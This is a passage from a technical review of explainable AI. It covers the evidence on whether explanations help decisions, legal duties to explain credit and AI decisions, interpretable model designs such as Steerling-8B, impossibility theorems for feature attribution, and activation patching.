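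Even the overall estimate of 0.09 may be too high. The effect was 0.05 and not statistically significant in studies with a low risk of bias, but 0.28 in those with a high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate fell to 0.07, with an interval that included zero. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but the differences between these types could be due to chance.

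The best current estimate is that, on average, an explanation adds little to the accuracy of decisions by people who already see the model's prediction. But explanations do help in some cases, and the clearest gains above came from tasks in which people could learn something simple, such as that a classifier relies on the background. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) suggests that explanations may help people learn which features of a task to pay attention to. Most experiments on decisions don't test this, because they measure performance while the AI is still giving advice.

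### Reasons for refusing credit

The law sometimes requires an explanation whether or not it improves anyone's decisions. In the United States, a lender that refuses a loan must give the applicant its "principal reasons" in an adverse action notice, a duty that Shanklin and colleagues examine in detail. The official commentary requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If a model made the decision, the reasons must therefore be true of that model and not merely plausible.

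The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and it can choose how it selects the reasons. In 2022 the federal consumer finance regulator stated that the duty to give reasons applies fully to complex algorithms. It withdrew this guidance in 2025, but the law and its commentary remain in force.

Researchers at Wells Fargo, a US bank, proposed the following procedure:

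1. Group related inputs into factors that an applicant can understand, such as credit history.
2. Choose the profile of an approved applicant as a baseline.
3. Use Shapley values to divide the difference between the two applicants' log odds of default among the factors.
4. Name the factors with the largest shares.

In their illustration, the bank's researchers use a strong applicant as the baseline, at the favourable 75th percentile on every input. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a baseline applicant who only just qualifies, because the notice should show where the application fell short of approval. There is some support for this in the commentary, where one of the example methods compares the applicant with people at or just above the passing score.

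Even with a suitable baseline, the procedure can leave out the most useful reasons. In their example, a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise the log odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

| Factor | Shapley value | Improvement if only this factor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
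| High use of existing credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries, but correcting either of the other two factors would help the applicant more. If the credit use figure were a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the last column can also fail when factors are redundant, as occlusion does. If either of two bad factors is enough on its own to trigger a penalty, neither would appear in the notice. The US rule requires the principal reasons to be true of the model but doesn't specify which of these rankings identifies them.

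### The European duties to explain

European law requires more than a list of factors. The EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 on the case of a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). The court held that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles her to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data to reach the result. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it. A company that claims the details are trade secrets must give them to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the interests of both sides.

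The explanation must therefore accurately describe how the system used this person's data, and she must be able to understand it. The court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed. Haag's estimate of −0.02 for counterfactuals is weak evidence against this use because it measures how accurately people classify cases. A rejected customer needs to know what to correct or contest, and none of the experiments above tested whether explanations help with that.

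Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring and lending. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand an explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

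The original date of application was 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law has since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, some to 2 December 2027 and others to 2 August 2028. It is less clear whether this also delays Article 86. The article is outside the chapter that contains those duties, but it depends on that chapter's classification of systems as high-risk.

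Under Article 86, the explanation must be true of the whole decision, including anything people contributed. Suppose a model gives a job applicant a low score, and a manager rejects the applicant after reading the score and a reference. A faithful feature attribution would explain the score, but the applicant would still not know how much the score influenced the manager.

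## Models built to be interpretable (2019–2026)

A lender that must give true reasons for a refusal could avoid much of this difficulty by using a model that people can read. Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) makes the best-known case for such intrinsically interpretable models over post-hoc explanation.

### Rudin's argument

Her argument has four premises:

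1. A post-hoc explanation can't match the model for every input. If it did, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original.
2. It is therefore wrong for some inputs, and users don't know which. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten. Even when the answers agree, the explanation may reach them from different features.
3. People often assume that an interpretable model would be less accurate, without showing it.
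4. In courts, hospitals and banks, a wrong explanation can do serious harm.

She concludes that nobody should use a black box for such decisions if an interpretable model performs as well.

Rudin's main example for the third premise is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. On data from a Florida county, three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS did. She also argues more generally that if many different models fit the same data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple.

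The first premise is most damaging to explanations that imitate the model, such as LIME's linear fits, and less damaging to partial statements about it. For example, "The bank would have granted the loan at an income of £45,000" may be exactly true of a network, and running the network once is enough to check it, even though the sentence could not replace the network. The third premise is most convincing for tables with a few meaningful columns, such as criminal records. Three rules about pixels would not be enough to interpret an X-ray, so for images and text the argument depends on whether designers can make neural networks interpretable without making them perform much worse.

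Another practical argument for post-hoc methods is that they work on models already in use. Madsen and colleagues point out that banks and insurers usually lack the expertise to design an interpretable network. They can choose a decision tree, which may not be competitive, or an off-the-shelf network trained by someone else without regard to explanation. Rudin and like-minded researchers reply that companies' convenience should not decide the matter, especially as laws begin to require explanations.

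These positions are more compatible than they sound. Rudin is arguing about which model to choose, which doesn't help a customer whom an existing network has already turned down. She also suggests that organisations offering a black box report how accurately interpretable models perform the same task, which would test her third premise case by case.

### Prototype networks

Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, describe prototype networks as networks that predict by comparing the input with representative cases learned during training. A well-known version for photographs of birds comes from *This Looks Like That* (2019), by Chen, Li and colleagues. It computes an output as follows:

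1. Convolutional layers turn the photograph into a grid of vectors, one for each patch.
2. The network measures the distance d between each patch's vector and each prototype, and converts it into a similarity, log[(d² + 1)/(d² + c)], where c is a tiny constant. It keeps the highest similarity for each prototype.
3. The score for each species is a weighted sum of these similarities.

During training, the procedure repeatedly replaces each prototype with the vector of the nearest patch from a training photograph, so a user can look at the patch. If a bird has a similarity of 3 to a red head and 1 to a striped wing, both with a weight of 1, the species scores 4, and exactly three quarters of that comes from the head. But the vectors come from unconstrained convolutional layers, so two patches may be close for a reason that a person looking at them would never guess, such as a subtle similarity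 in lighting.

P2ExNet, the prototype network from Mercier and colleagues, compares patches of a time series with prototypes. They tested it on eight datasets and reported performance comparable to an ordinary network's. The result supports Rudin's claim that interpretable models need not be less accurate, but it doesn't show whether the prototypes explain the decisions well.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

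A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people have named, then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues introduced the approach for neural networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). For a tumour classifier, the concepts might be "irregular edge" and "calcium deposits". If the network gives them values of 0.9 and 0.1, and the final layer has weights of 2 and 3, the score for "malignant" is 2 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.1 = 2.1. A radiologist who sees that the edge is smooth can set the first concept to 0, which lowers the score to 0.3.

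Training requires labels for the concepts as well as the answer. It usually minimises two errors, one for the concepts and one for the answer. Minimising the answer error creates a problem called concept leakage, in which the network can improve its answers by storing extra information in a concept's value. It might give "irregular edge" a value of 0.90 for scans from one hospital and 0.95 for scans from another, and the final layer could learn to use the difference. The value would still look correct to a radiologist, and its contribution to the score would still be exact, but the name "irregular edge" would no longer fully describe what it represents.

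Koh and colleagues addressed this by training the final layer separately on the true concept labels. Because these labels are only 0 or 1, they contain no hidden code for the layer to learn. But the layer also cannot use any helpful information outside the list of concepts, which can make the answers worse.

A related problem affects systems in which one network selects the important words and a second predicts from them. Madsen and colleagues report that the selecting network often learns to encode the answer in its selection. For instance, it could select the first word of every positive review and the last word of every negative one. The second network would then be accurate, but the selected words would not show why a review was positive or negative.

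### The dispute over attention

Many text classifiers of the 2010s used a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word and produces a vector h_i at each position. Attention then combined these vectors:

summary = Σ a_i h_i, where every a_i is at least 0 and they add up to 1

Since the attention weights a_i are part of the computation, researchers often treated a large weight as a sign that the word was important. Jain and Wallace challenged this in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They found that the weights often correlated poorly with gradient-based measures of importance, and that very different weights for the same text could leave the prediction almost unchanged.

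In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had altered a trained network's attention weights one text at a time, although the network had learned those weights together with its other parameters. They instead trained entire networks to make the same predictions with different attention weights. They then gave the original and the new weights to a simpler model that processed each word separately. The original weights helped that model more, so they contained information about which words mattered. On some datasets, however, giving every word the same weight worked about as well as learned attention, so attention could explain little there.

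A two-word text shows how both results are possible. Suppose the recurrent network has carried the meaning of "terrible" into both positions, so that h_1 = h_2. The summary is then the same for every choice of weights, and a weight of 1 on the other word gives the same prediction as a weight of 1 on "terrible". Madsen and colleagues explain that attention shows the importance of each vector, but a black box produced the vectors and may have moved information between words. Wiegreffe and Pinter were right that other weights could exist without making the learned ones useless, but a user who wants to know which word caused the prediction can't rely on the weights alone.

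Building an attribution into a network also leaves open how to divide the credit. Ji and colleagues describe models of the form

f(x) = Σ α_i(x) x_i + constant

in which the network produces a separate set of coefficients for each input. At (2, 1), the small network 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) has an output of 1. With a constant of 0, the coefficients (0.5, 0) and (0, 1) both give that output, but the first pair credits only x1 and the second only x2. Designers therefore add constraints. If the coefficients must be non-negative and add up to 1, like attention weights, only (0, 1) remains. If they must match the gradient, both are 0 and the constant is 1. Each constraint produces a definite answer, but neither shows that it is the right one.

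### Steerling-8B and the five conditions

Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable language models, has applied several of these ideas on a much larger scale. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's Steerling-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters. Julius Adebayo, who led the randomisation tests of heatmaps, supervised the project. Guide Labs offers the model through its own product, so it has an interest in the result, and all the figures below are its own. It has released the model and the materials needed to compute its explanations, so outsiders can check them.

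The paper calls a model inherently interpretable if its training satisfies five conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | How Steerling-8B is meant to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The variables in the explanation take part in computing the output | A layer of concepts just before the output |
| Agreement | The explanation predicts the effect of an intervention on the logit to within a tolerance ξ | Each concept adds a known amount to the logit |
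| Validity | The interventions are of a kind the model met in training | Training on text with masked words |
| Interpretation | Each variable's description is accurate | Training on labels for 33,732 concepts |
| Coverage | The variables account for at least a fraction ζ of the prediction, and the rest is reported | Training that discourages reliance on the rest |

The first three conditions concern the effects of the variables, and the last two concern how people interpret them. A leaking concept can meet the first three and fail the fourth. The definition applies to a particular kind of explanation and a particular set of interventions, so it is more precise than simply calling a model "interpretable". But the user chooses ξ and ζ, and a model can pass with one choice and fail with another.

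### Training with masked inputs

Deleting a word from a prompt usually creates an off-distribution input. One solution is to include such inputs in training. In 2024, Andreas Madsen and colleagues described fine-tuning general-purpose language models on texts with missing words, without changing the architecture. Researchers could then delete a supposedly important word and measure how the output changed, using a kind of input the model had been trained on.

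Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns to restore damaged text instead of only predicting the next word. During training, it predicts the original words after a random share of them has been replaced with a mask symbol, so the mask comes to stand for "no information at this position". To find out which words in a prompt mattered, its developer uses integrated gradients with the mask's vector as the baseline.

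This is a much better baseline than a vector of zeros, but integrated gradients also uses the points between the baseline and the input. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues describe these points as states on which the model was trained, but it was trained on masks and real words, not on vectors between them. Replacing one word at a time with a mask would avoid those intermediate vectors. Like occlusion, it would still miss two redundant words, even if the model had been trained with the mask.

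### The additive concept layer

An ordinary transformer calculates its logits from a final vector h. Steerling-8B first splits this vector into three parts:

h = k + u + r

Here k is a weighted sum of vectors for named concepts, such as a topic or a tone. The second part, u, is a weighted sum for concepts that the model found by itself and that have no names in the training labels. There are about three times as many of these. The remainder, r, is whatever the concepts leave out. The logit of a word y is the product of h with that word's output weights W_y, so it splits in the same way:

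logit of y = k·W_y + u·W_y + r·W_y

After the second stage of training, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute at each position. Suppose the named concepts add 1.5 to a logit, including 1.2 from "genetics", the unnamed concepts add 0.8, and the remainder adds 0.2, for a total of 2.5. Removing "genetics" while leaving the other parts unchanged lowers the logit by exactly 1.2.

Because r is defined as h minus the other two parts, the sum would be exact even if the concept vectors were random. The explanation is informative only if the concepts have accurate names and r is small. Training therefore rewards the model for predicting the concept labels, penalises overlap between k and u, and sometimes deletes r so that the model can't depend on it. The company also tried a version without r, but kept r because the model lost too much capability without it.

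The company reports that concepts account for 0.876 of the size of the logits. This figure includes the unnamed concepts, so it doesn't show how much of that a person could interpret. It also adds up absolute values. If k contributes 3, u contributes −2.5 and r contributes 0.5, the measure is 5.5/6, or 0.92, although r supplies half of the final logit of 1.

Another measure, the average error in predicting the named concepts, is reported as 0.002 after rounding, which is weak evidence that the model recognises the right concepts. Almost all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given passage. In the company's test of its labelling program, each passage received about eight concepts. At that rate, a model that ignored the text and always predicted each concept's average frequency would have an error of at most 0.0023.

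The names have better support. A language model tagged 44 million passages, an algorithm grouped the tags, and the language model named the groups. Eight people then rated how well names for 34 concepts fit lists of typical words, without knowing where each name came from. They gave the automatic names an average of 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by people and 2.72 for the better of two kinds of deliberately wrong name. These ratings don't show whether the names match what Steerling-8B learned. For the trained model, the language model that had written the names rated how well each one matched the words its concept promotes, giving an average of 3.77 out of 5.

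Steering tests give more direct evidence. In these tests, researchers add a concept's vector inside the model to push its text towards that concept. After the first stage of training, steering made the chosen concept more present, but the text became less fluent, and roughly a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues attribute these problems to the lack of such additions in training. After they added short training phases for steering, the average score for the concept's presence rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2. So even when the architecture gives a concept its own vector, changing that vector may not have the expected effect until the model has been trained for that intervention.

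### The cost at larger scale

The paper's main claim is that the concept layer does not hurt larger models more than smaller ones. To test this, the company trained ordinary next-word models and diffusion models, each with and without the layer, over a roughly thousandfold range of compute. For each compute budget C, it estimated the lowest loss (prediction error) achievable at any model size, and fitted a curve in which this loss is proportional to C^α.

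| Type of model | α without concepts | α with concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Next-word | −0.060 | −0.070 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 |

For next-word models, ten times more compute multiplies the loss by 0.87 without the concept layer and by 0.85 with it. The list of concepts has the same length at every scale, so the layer takes up about 89% of the parameters in a model with 10 million and only 4% in Steerling-8B. This puts the smallest models at a disadvantage, which the paper acknowledges makes the curves steeper, so the slightly faster improvement with the layer doesn't mean that concepts help. The results are good evidence that the layer's penalty did not grow over the tested range. Extrapolating the diffusion curve, with an extra term for loss that no amount of compute removes, predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was slightly worse, at 2.72.

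The measures of interpretability also improved with compute in these experiments, but not all of them kept improving during the training of Steerling-8B. Measured overlap between named and unnamed concepts fell from 1.907 to 1.546 in the second stage, then rose to 2.863 when the company trained the model to follow instructions. More overlap makes it harder to tell which part of an answer the named concepts explain.

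Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven standard benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, all trained on 2 to 16 times more compute, averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%, with a mean of 57.8%. Steerling-8B's average was about 11% lower than that mean, close to the company's description of "within approximately 10%", but almost 16 percentage points below that of the best model, OLMo 2. After instruction training, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on a different set of six benchmarks, 26% lower than the mean of 45.4% for five peers.

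These comparisons show that a model of this size can have a concept layer and still be useful, but not how much the layer reduces accuracy, because the models also differ in compute, training data and, in most cases, method of generating text. For example, Steerling-8B's first training stage included little mathematics and code. A fairer comparison would use a second 8-billion-parameter model with the same data and training but no concept layer, and the benchmark tables do not include one.

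### What remains unexplained

The definition Madsen, Ismail and colleagues use covers specified questions about an output, not every neuron or attention head. They do not claim that people can understand the whole model. The unnamed concepts and the remainder also contribute to the model's answers. The labels show only that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, not which words express it. The model can list training passages similar to its output, but the researchers say this similarity does not establish that those passages influenced the answer.

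Below the concept layer, Steerling-8B is still a transformer whose internal steps have no labels. If a prompt about a patient's scan activates a concept called "oncology", the layer can show how much that concept raised the logit of the next word, but not how the transformer got from the prompt to "oncology".

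## What an attribution score cannot tell its reader (2022–2026)

Steerling-8B's developer uses integrated gradients to identify which words in a prompt mattered, and others apply the method to pixels or loan applications. Readers often want to act on these scores. A rejected loan applicant who sees a large score for income, for example, will want to know whether earning slightly more would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that scores from integrated gradients and SHAP may contain no information about whether such a change would help.

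### One score, three behaviours

Suppose a model has a single feature t, the baseline is 0 and the input is 1. Completeness then fixes the attribution to t at the output for 1 minus the output for 0, because no other feature can account for part of the difference.

| Model | t = 0 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.9 | t = 1 | t = 1.1 | Attribution at t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line: f(t) = t | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
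| Peak: climbs to 2, then falls | 0 | 2 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Plateau: climbs to 1, then stays level | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the input, the first model's output is rising, the second's is falling and the third's is flat, yet all three get an attribution of 1. For the second model, the peak, integrated gradients averages a slope of 4 over the first half of the path and −2 over the second half. A network with only two hidden units can compute the peak, which equals 4·ReLU(t) − 6·ReLU(t − 0.5).

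Any score is compatible with any slope at the input, because the model's output can rise or fall by the necessary amount on the way to that input.

The small network f(x1, x2) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) has the same problem. At (2, 1), integrated gradients gives x1 a score of 2/3. But if x2 stays at 1, changing x1 to any other non-negative value leaves the output at 1. The score is a correct share of the output's rise from the baseline, but it doesn't predict how the output would respond to a change in x1.

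### The theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues treat interpreting attribution scores as a hypothesis test. The reader must use the scores to decide, for example, whether a small increase in a feature would raise or lower the output. Sensitivity is the probability of answering "raise" when that is true, and specificity is the probability of answering "lower" when that is true. They measure each on the model for which the reader does worst.

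Someone who ignores the scores and answers "raise" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. The two add up to 1 whatever the percentage. By the theorem, no way of reading complete and linear attributions can guarantee a higher sum.

The line and the peak both have a score of 1, so the reader must treat them alike. A reader who answers "raise" with probability p is right with probability p for the line and 1 − p for the peak.

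The problem remains when a model has more features. Suppose a model adds up separate functions, one for each feature. Linearity lets us compute each function's attributions separately. Integrated gradients and SHAP give all of a function's attribution to the one feature it depends on, and completeness fixes the amount. We can therefore swap the line for the peak in any of these functions without changing any scores.

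The argument assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough for a model to behave one way near the input and compensate elsewhere, a condition neural networks easily meet. It also assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the region the reader is asking about. If the baseline were entirely inside, the score would describe a change within that region and could rule out some behaviours there.

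The result also applies to other uses of attributions. An engineer who wants to know whether a classifier ignores a hospital tag has to determine whether its output changes with the tag, and a rejected applicant has to determine whether changing a feature would raise or lower the model's output. Among versions of SHAP, the result covers only the common one that fills in missing features from other data as if the features were independent.

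### How often the scores mislead

A worst-case theorem does not show whether ordinary models resemble the worst case. But attribution can fail on many inputs to a single model. If the output rises from 0 to reach 1 at t = 0.5 and then falls back to 0 at t = 1, the attribution is positive for every input between 0.5 and 1, even though the output is falling throughout that range.

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight datasets and reported the results as ROC curves, which plot sensitivity against the false-alarm rate as the threshold for answering "yes" varies. Random guessing gives a diagonal line, and the curves for integrated gradients and SHAP were often close to it. These experiments matter more than the theorem to someone with an ordinary trained network, because they suggest that the problem is not confined to specially constructed functions. However, the paper gives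 no summary figures for the curves, so it is hard to say how much better one method was than another.

### Questions the theorem leaves alone

The theorem does not apply to linear models. If the output is 3t for an input t, the attribution is 3 times the distance from the baseline, and anyone who knows the baseline can work out the slope. Real networks fall somewhere between linear models and the worst case, but nobody can tell from the scores alone where a given network falls.

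The theorem also does not apply to plain gradients when the question is about infinitesimal changes. The small network's gradient of 0 at (2, 1) cannot explain the output, but it correctly gives the effect of a tiny change. The gradient can mislead about larger changes. For example, at (0.50, 0.49) it is 1 for each feature, yet raising x1 by 0.5 raises the output by only 0.01.

The theorem doesn't undermine comparisons with the baseline either. If a customer asks why their insurance premium is £200 above a typical customer's, complete attributions still add up to £200. Readers go wrong when they take "income accounts for £80 of the difference" as a prediction of how a slightly higher income would change the premium.

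### Querying the model directly

Anyone who can run the model can answer the reader's question without attributions. In the small network, this takes two runs, one with x1 set to 1.9 and one with x1 set to 2.1, and the output is 1 both times. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first, then evaluating the model repeatedly on inputs that answer it.

The number of runs needed depends on how many features may change together. The estimate for ten features is about 20,000 runs, but this is rough because the proof behind it does not allow for points at the edge of the region. That many runs is manageable, since RISE also takes thousands per image, but the approach can't be extended to whole photographs. Trying just three values of each feature in every combination takes 59,049 runs for ten features and about 3.5 billion for twenty.

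Querying the model cannot rule out the worst case either, because a sufficiently irregular model could do anything between the points tested. Random sampling can show only that exceptions are probably rare. If the output drops in 1% of the region, 300 random runs will miss the drop about 5% of the time, and they will miss a smaller exception more often. The investigator at least knows this risk, unlike someone reading an attribution.

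A rejected applicant usually can't run the bank's model. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) studied how outsiders without such access, either an auditor or a group of users, can pool the decisions and explanations they have received and look for inconsistencies. They proved upper and lower bounds on the number of queries this takes and concluded that such auditing is hard.

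### What one explanation reveals about other inputs

The exception for gradients covers only changes too small to matter in practice. A reader who wants to know about other inputs, even nearby ones, needs more. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, proposed a way to measure how much an explanation helps with that:

1. Start with all the models the reader considers possible, and keep those that give the known output for this input.
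2. Of these, keep only the ones that would also have the same explanation.
3. Compare how flexible the two sets are. If the second is less flexible, the explanation is informative.

Rademacher complexity measures how flexible a set of models is. It is calculated by drawing random inputs, labelling each +1 or −1 by coin toss, and finding how closely the best model in the set can match the labels, on average. If the models that share an explanation can match random labels as well as the full set can, the explanation has not narrowed down what the model does elsewhere.

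By this measure, gradients are uninformative if the reader knows only that the model is differentiable and its outputs lie between −1 and 1. Suppose the output at t = 1 is 0.5 and the slope there is −2. A smooth curve can have that slope there, then turn sharply and pass through any ten other points. Limiting the curve's steepness does not prevent this, but also limiting how fast the slope can change makes the gradient informative. If the slope can change by at most 4 per unit of t, the output at t = 0.9 must be between 0.68 and 0.72.

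A model can also look simple overall and still have uninformative gradients. Günther and colleagues give the example of a function that stays close to a straight line but has tiny, steep wiggles. Its gradient at any point depends on the wiggles. Image classifiers may well be like this, because Smilkov and colleagues saw gradients change sharply when they added noise too faint for a person to see.

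SHAP uses the model's behaviour over much more of the input space, but SHAP values at an input depend only on the model's average output and on points that share at least one feature value with that input. A decision tree of unlimited depth can match random labels at other points by putting each in a tiny leaf that contains no points sharing a feature value with the input. Günther and colleagues therefore find SHAP uninformative for trees of unlimited depth, but informative for trees of limited depth if the test uses enough points.

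They conclude that without further assurances, current local explanations of complex models are "meaningless". This goes too far, as one of their own results shows. If a model adds up separate functions of each feature, SHAP recovers exactly how far each function's value lies above or below its average, which is about as good an account of a single decision as one could want. Yet they still count SHAP as uninformative if those functions are trees of unlimited depth, because the explanation doesn't limit what the model does with other inputs. Their measure tests whether a reader can generalise from an explanation, but some readers only want to know about their own case.

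The same caution applies to their remark that it is hard to imagine such explanations satisfying Article 86 of the EU AI Act. That article concerns the main elements of one decision, and an explanation may comply without helping to predict other decisions.

Their proposed remedy is useful whichever view one takes. A developer can report how far an explanation remains valid, for example by stating a radius around the input and a limit on how fast the explanation changes within it. For the small network at (2, 1), the developer could report that the gradient is 0 for every input within a distance of 1.4, so the reader would know that no change within that distance affects the output. Similarly, if a counterfactual search has found the nearest input with a different decision, every closer input must have the original decision. In practice, searches usually find only some nearby input, so closer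 inputs may also have a different decision.

### Helpful advice can't always be stable

Desirable properties other than completeness and linearity also cause problems. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022) proves that two of them can conflict for any method that gives each feature a score. One is that the scores should point towards a change that would improve the decision, if such a change is within reach. The other is that the scores should vary continuously with the input, so that nearly identical people get nearly identical explanations.

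A model with one feature is enough to show the conflict. Suppose it approves applicants whose value is at most 1 or at least 3, and applicants can change their value by up to 1.2. An applicant at 1.5 can only get approved by lowering the value, so the score must be negative. An applicant at 2.5 can only get approved by raising it, so the score must be positive. If the score varies continuously, it must be 0 somewhere in between, and an applicant there gets no advice even though approval is within reach.

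Some abrupt changes are therefore unavoidable if explanations are to be useful as advice, which affects how one should judge the fragility that Ghorbani and colleagues found in heatmaps. Showing the applicant both options would avoid the conflict in this example, which is another reason to give people several counterfactuals, as Wachter and colleagues suggest.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, concerns rankings of strongly correlated features, such as income and savings. One training run may produce a model that relies more on income, and another may produce an equally accurate model that relies more on savings. A ranking method that is faithful to both models has to put income first for one and savings first for the other, so its rankings can be stable only if it leaves the pair unranked. The core proof takes four lines, and a computer has checked it. The result is a reason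 not to treat a ranking as a fact about the data or about creditworthiness, but a ranking can still correctly explain one particular trained model.

### Methods that give up the axioms

Several researchers have responded by abandoning completeness or linearity. *Prospector Heads* (2024) presents an attribution method whose scores for the parts of an input need not add up to the prediction, and cites the theorem as a main motivation. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) keeps linearity but rejects completeness as too restrictive. It defines explanations for functions that are 1 inside some region and 0 outside it, then adds these up to explain more complicated models. Both methods fall outside the theorem because they aren't complete, but random scores aren't complete either, so this doesn't show that the methods can answer the reader's question.

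Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) make a stronger case for their exemption in *Matryoshka Attribution*. Their method ranks a language model's internal components, such as neurons, by how much a chosen behaviour depends on them. At each training step it picks a random number k, mostly preserves the k highest-ranked components, and largely replaces the activations of the rest with those from a different prompt. It then adjusts the ranking to better preserve the original behaviour. They point out that adding the same constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so completeness places no constraint on it. More importantly, the user chooses what the method optimises, as Bilodeau and colleagues had called for.

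The method scored 5.6 on a public benchmark for finding important components, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The benchmark measures how well the top-ranked components preserve the model's behaviour, which is almost exactly what the method was trained to optimise. This overlap is not a problem if a researcher wants to know which components are enough to preserve a behaviour. But the ranking comes from many prompts for the same task and may not hold for a particular prompt.

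## Changing activations and tracing one prompt through the network (2022–2026)

Matryoshka Attribution replaces activations on many prompts to rank a model's components for a whole task. Replacing them on one prompt can help explain one output. It also tests whether the network uses the information in an activation. If changing the activation changes the output, the network depends on it for that prompt. A probe cannot establish this, as the example with random weights showed.

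### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a network with its value from another run and measures the change in output. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

1. Clean run: give the model "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its activations. The model answers "Paris".
2. Corrupted run: give it "The Colosseum is in" and record the output. The model now favours "Rome".
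3. Patched run: give it "The Colosseum is in" again, but overwrite one activation with its value from the clean run, and let the later layers continue from there.

A recovery score expresses how much of the original output the patch brings back:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is a measure of the output, such as the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". If this difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, the recovery is 6/8, or 0.75. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same formula to the probability of the correct answer and multiplies it by 100. An investigator repeats the patched run for each component to find out which ones matter.

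In the small network f(x1, x2) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), let the clean input be (2, 1) and the corrupted input (0, 0).

| Run | Input | Hidden activation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (2, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Patched | (0, 0) | 0, from the clean run | 1 |

Patching the hidden unit fully restores the output, so its recovery is 1. Grad-CAM gave this unit no credit, but patching, like DeepLIFT, compares the unit's activation with its value from another run.

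Patching either input feature alone into the corrupted run also raises the output to 1. Each feature therefore has a recovery of 1, and these scores can't be shares of the output because they add up to 2. The result also depends on the direction of the patch, because patching one feature from (0, 0) into the run on (2, 1) is the same as occlusion and doesn't change the output.

### Tracing a fact through GPT-2

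In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used patching to study where a language model recalls facts. Their main model was GPT-2 XL, a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters. It keeps a vector for each token (a word or part of a word) and updates that vector in each layer. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's vector separately. Both add their results to the vector.

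For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", researchers added random noise to the vectors for the subject, "The Space Needle", which made the model less likely to answer "Seattle". They then restored one vector at a time, at one token and one layer, and measured how much of the lost probability returned.

Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the vector for the subject's last token at layer 15 brought back 8.7 points, almost half of the loss. This effect in the middle layers, many words before the answer, was the new finding. Restoring vectors from late layers at the end of the prompt also had a large effect, as expected, because the model computes its answer from them.

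They also restored the MLP and attention contributions separately. At the subject's last token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for the MLPs, compared with 1.6 for attention. They then restored a vector but kept the later MLPs at that token fixed at their corrupted values. Restoring a vector in the lowest layers no longer had its effect, so that effect must have passed through the MLPs. Fixing attention in the same way caused no similar loss. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model processes the last token of its name, and that attention later copies this information to the end of the prompt.

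To test this, they edited the weights of one middle MLP to insert new facts, such as the Space Needle being in Paris. On a standard benchmark, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. This shows that an MLP in that region can supply a fact, but not that the original fact was stored there. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer scored 99.6% on the same measure. The patching results are better evidence of where the original computation happened, although they depend on how the researchers corrupted the prompt.

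### The choice of corrupted prompt

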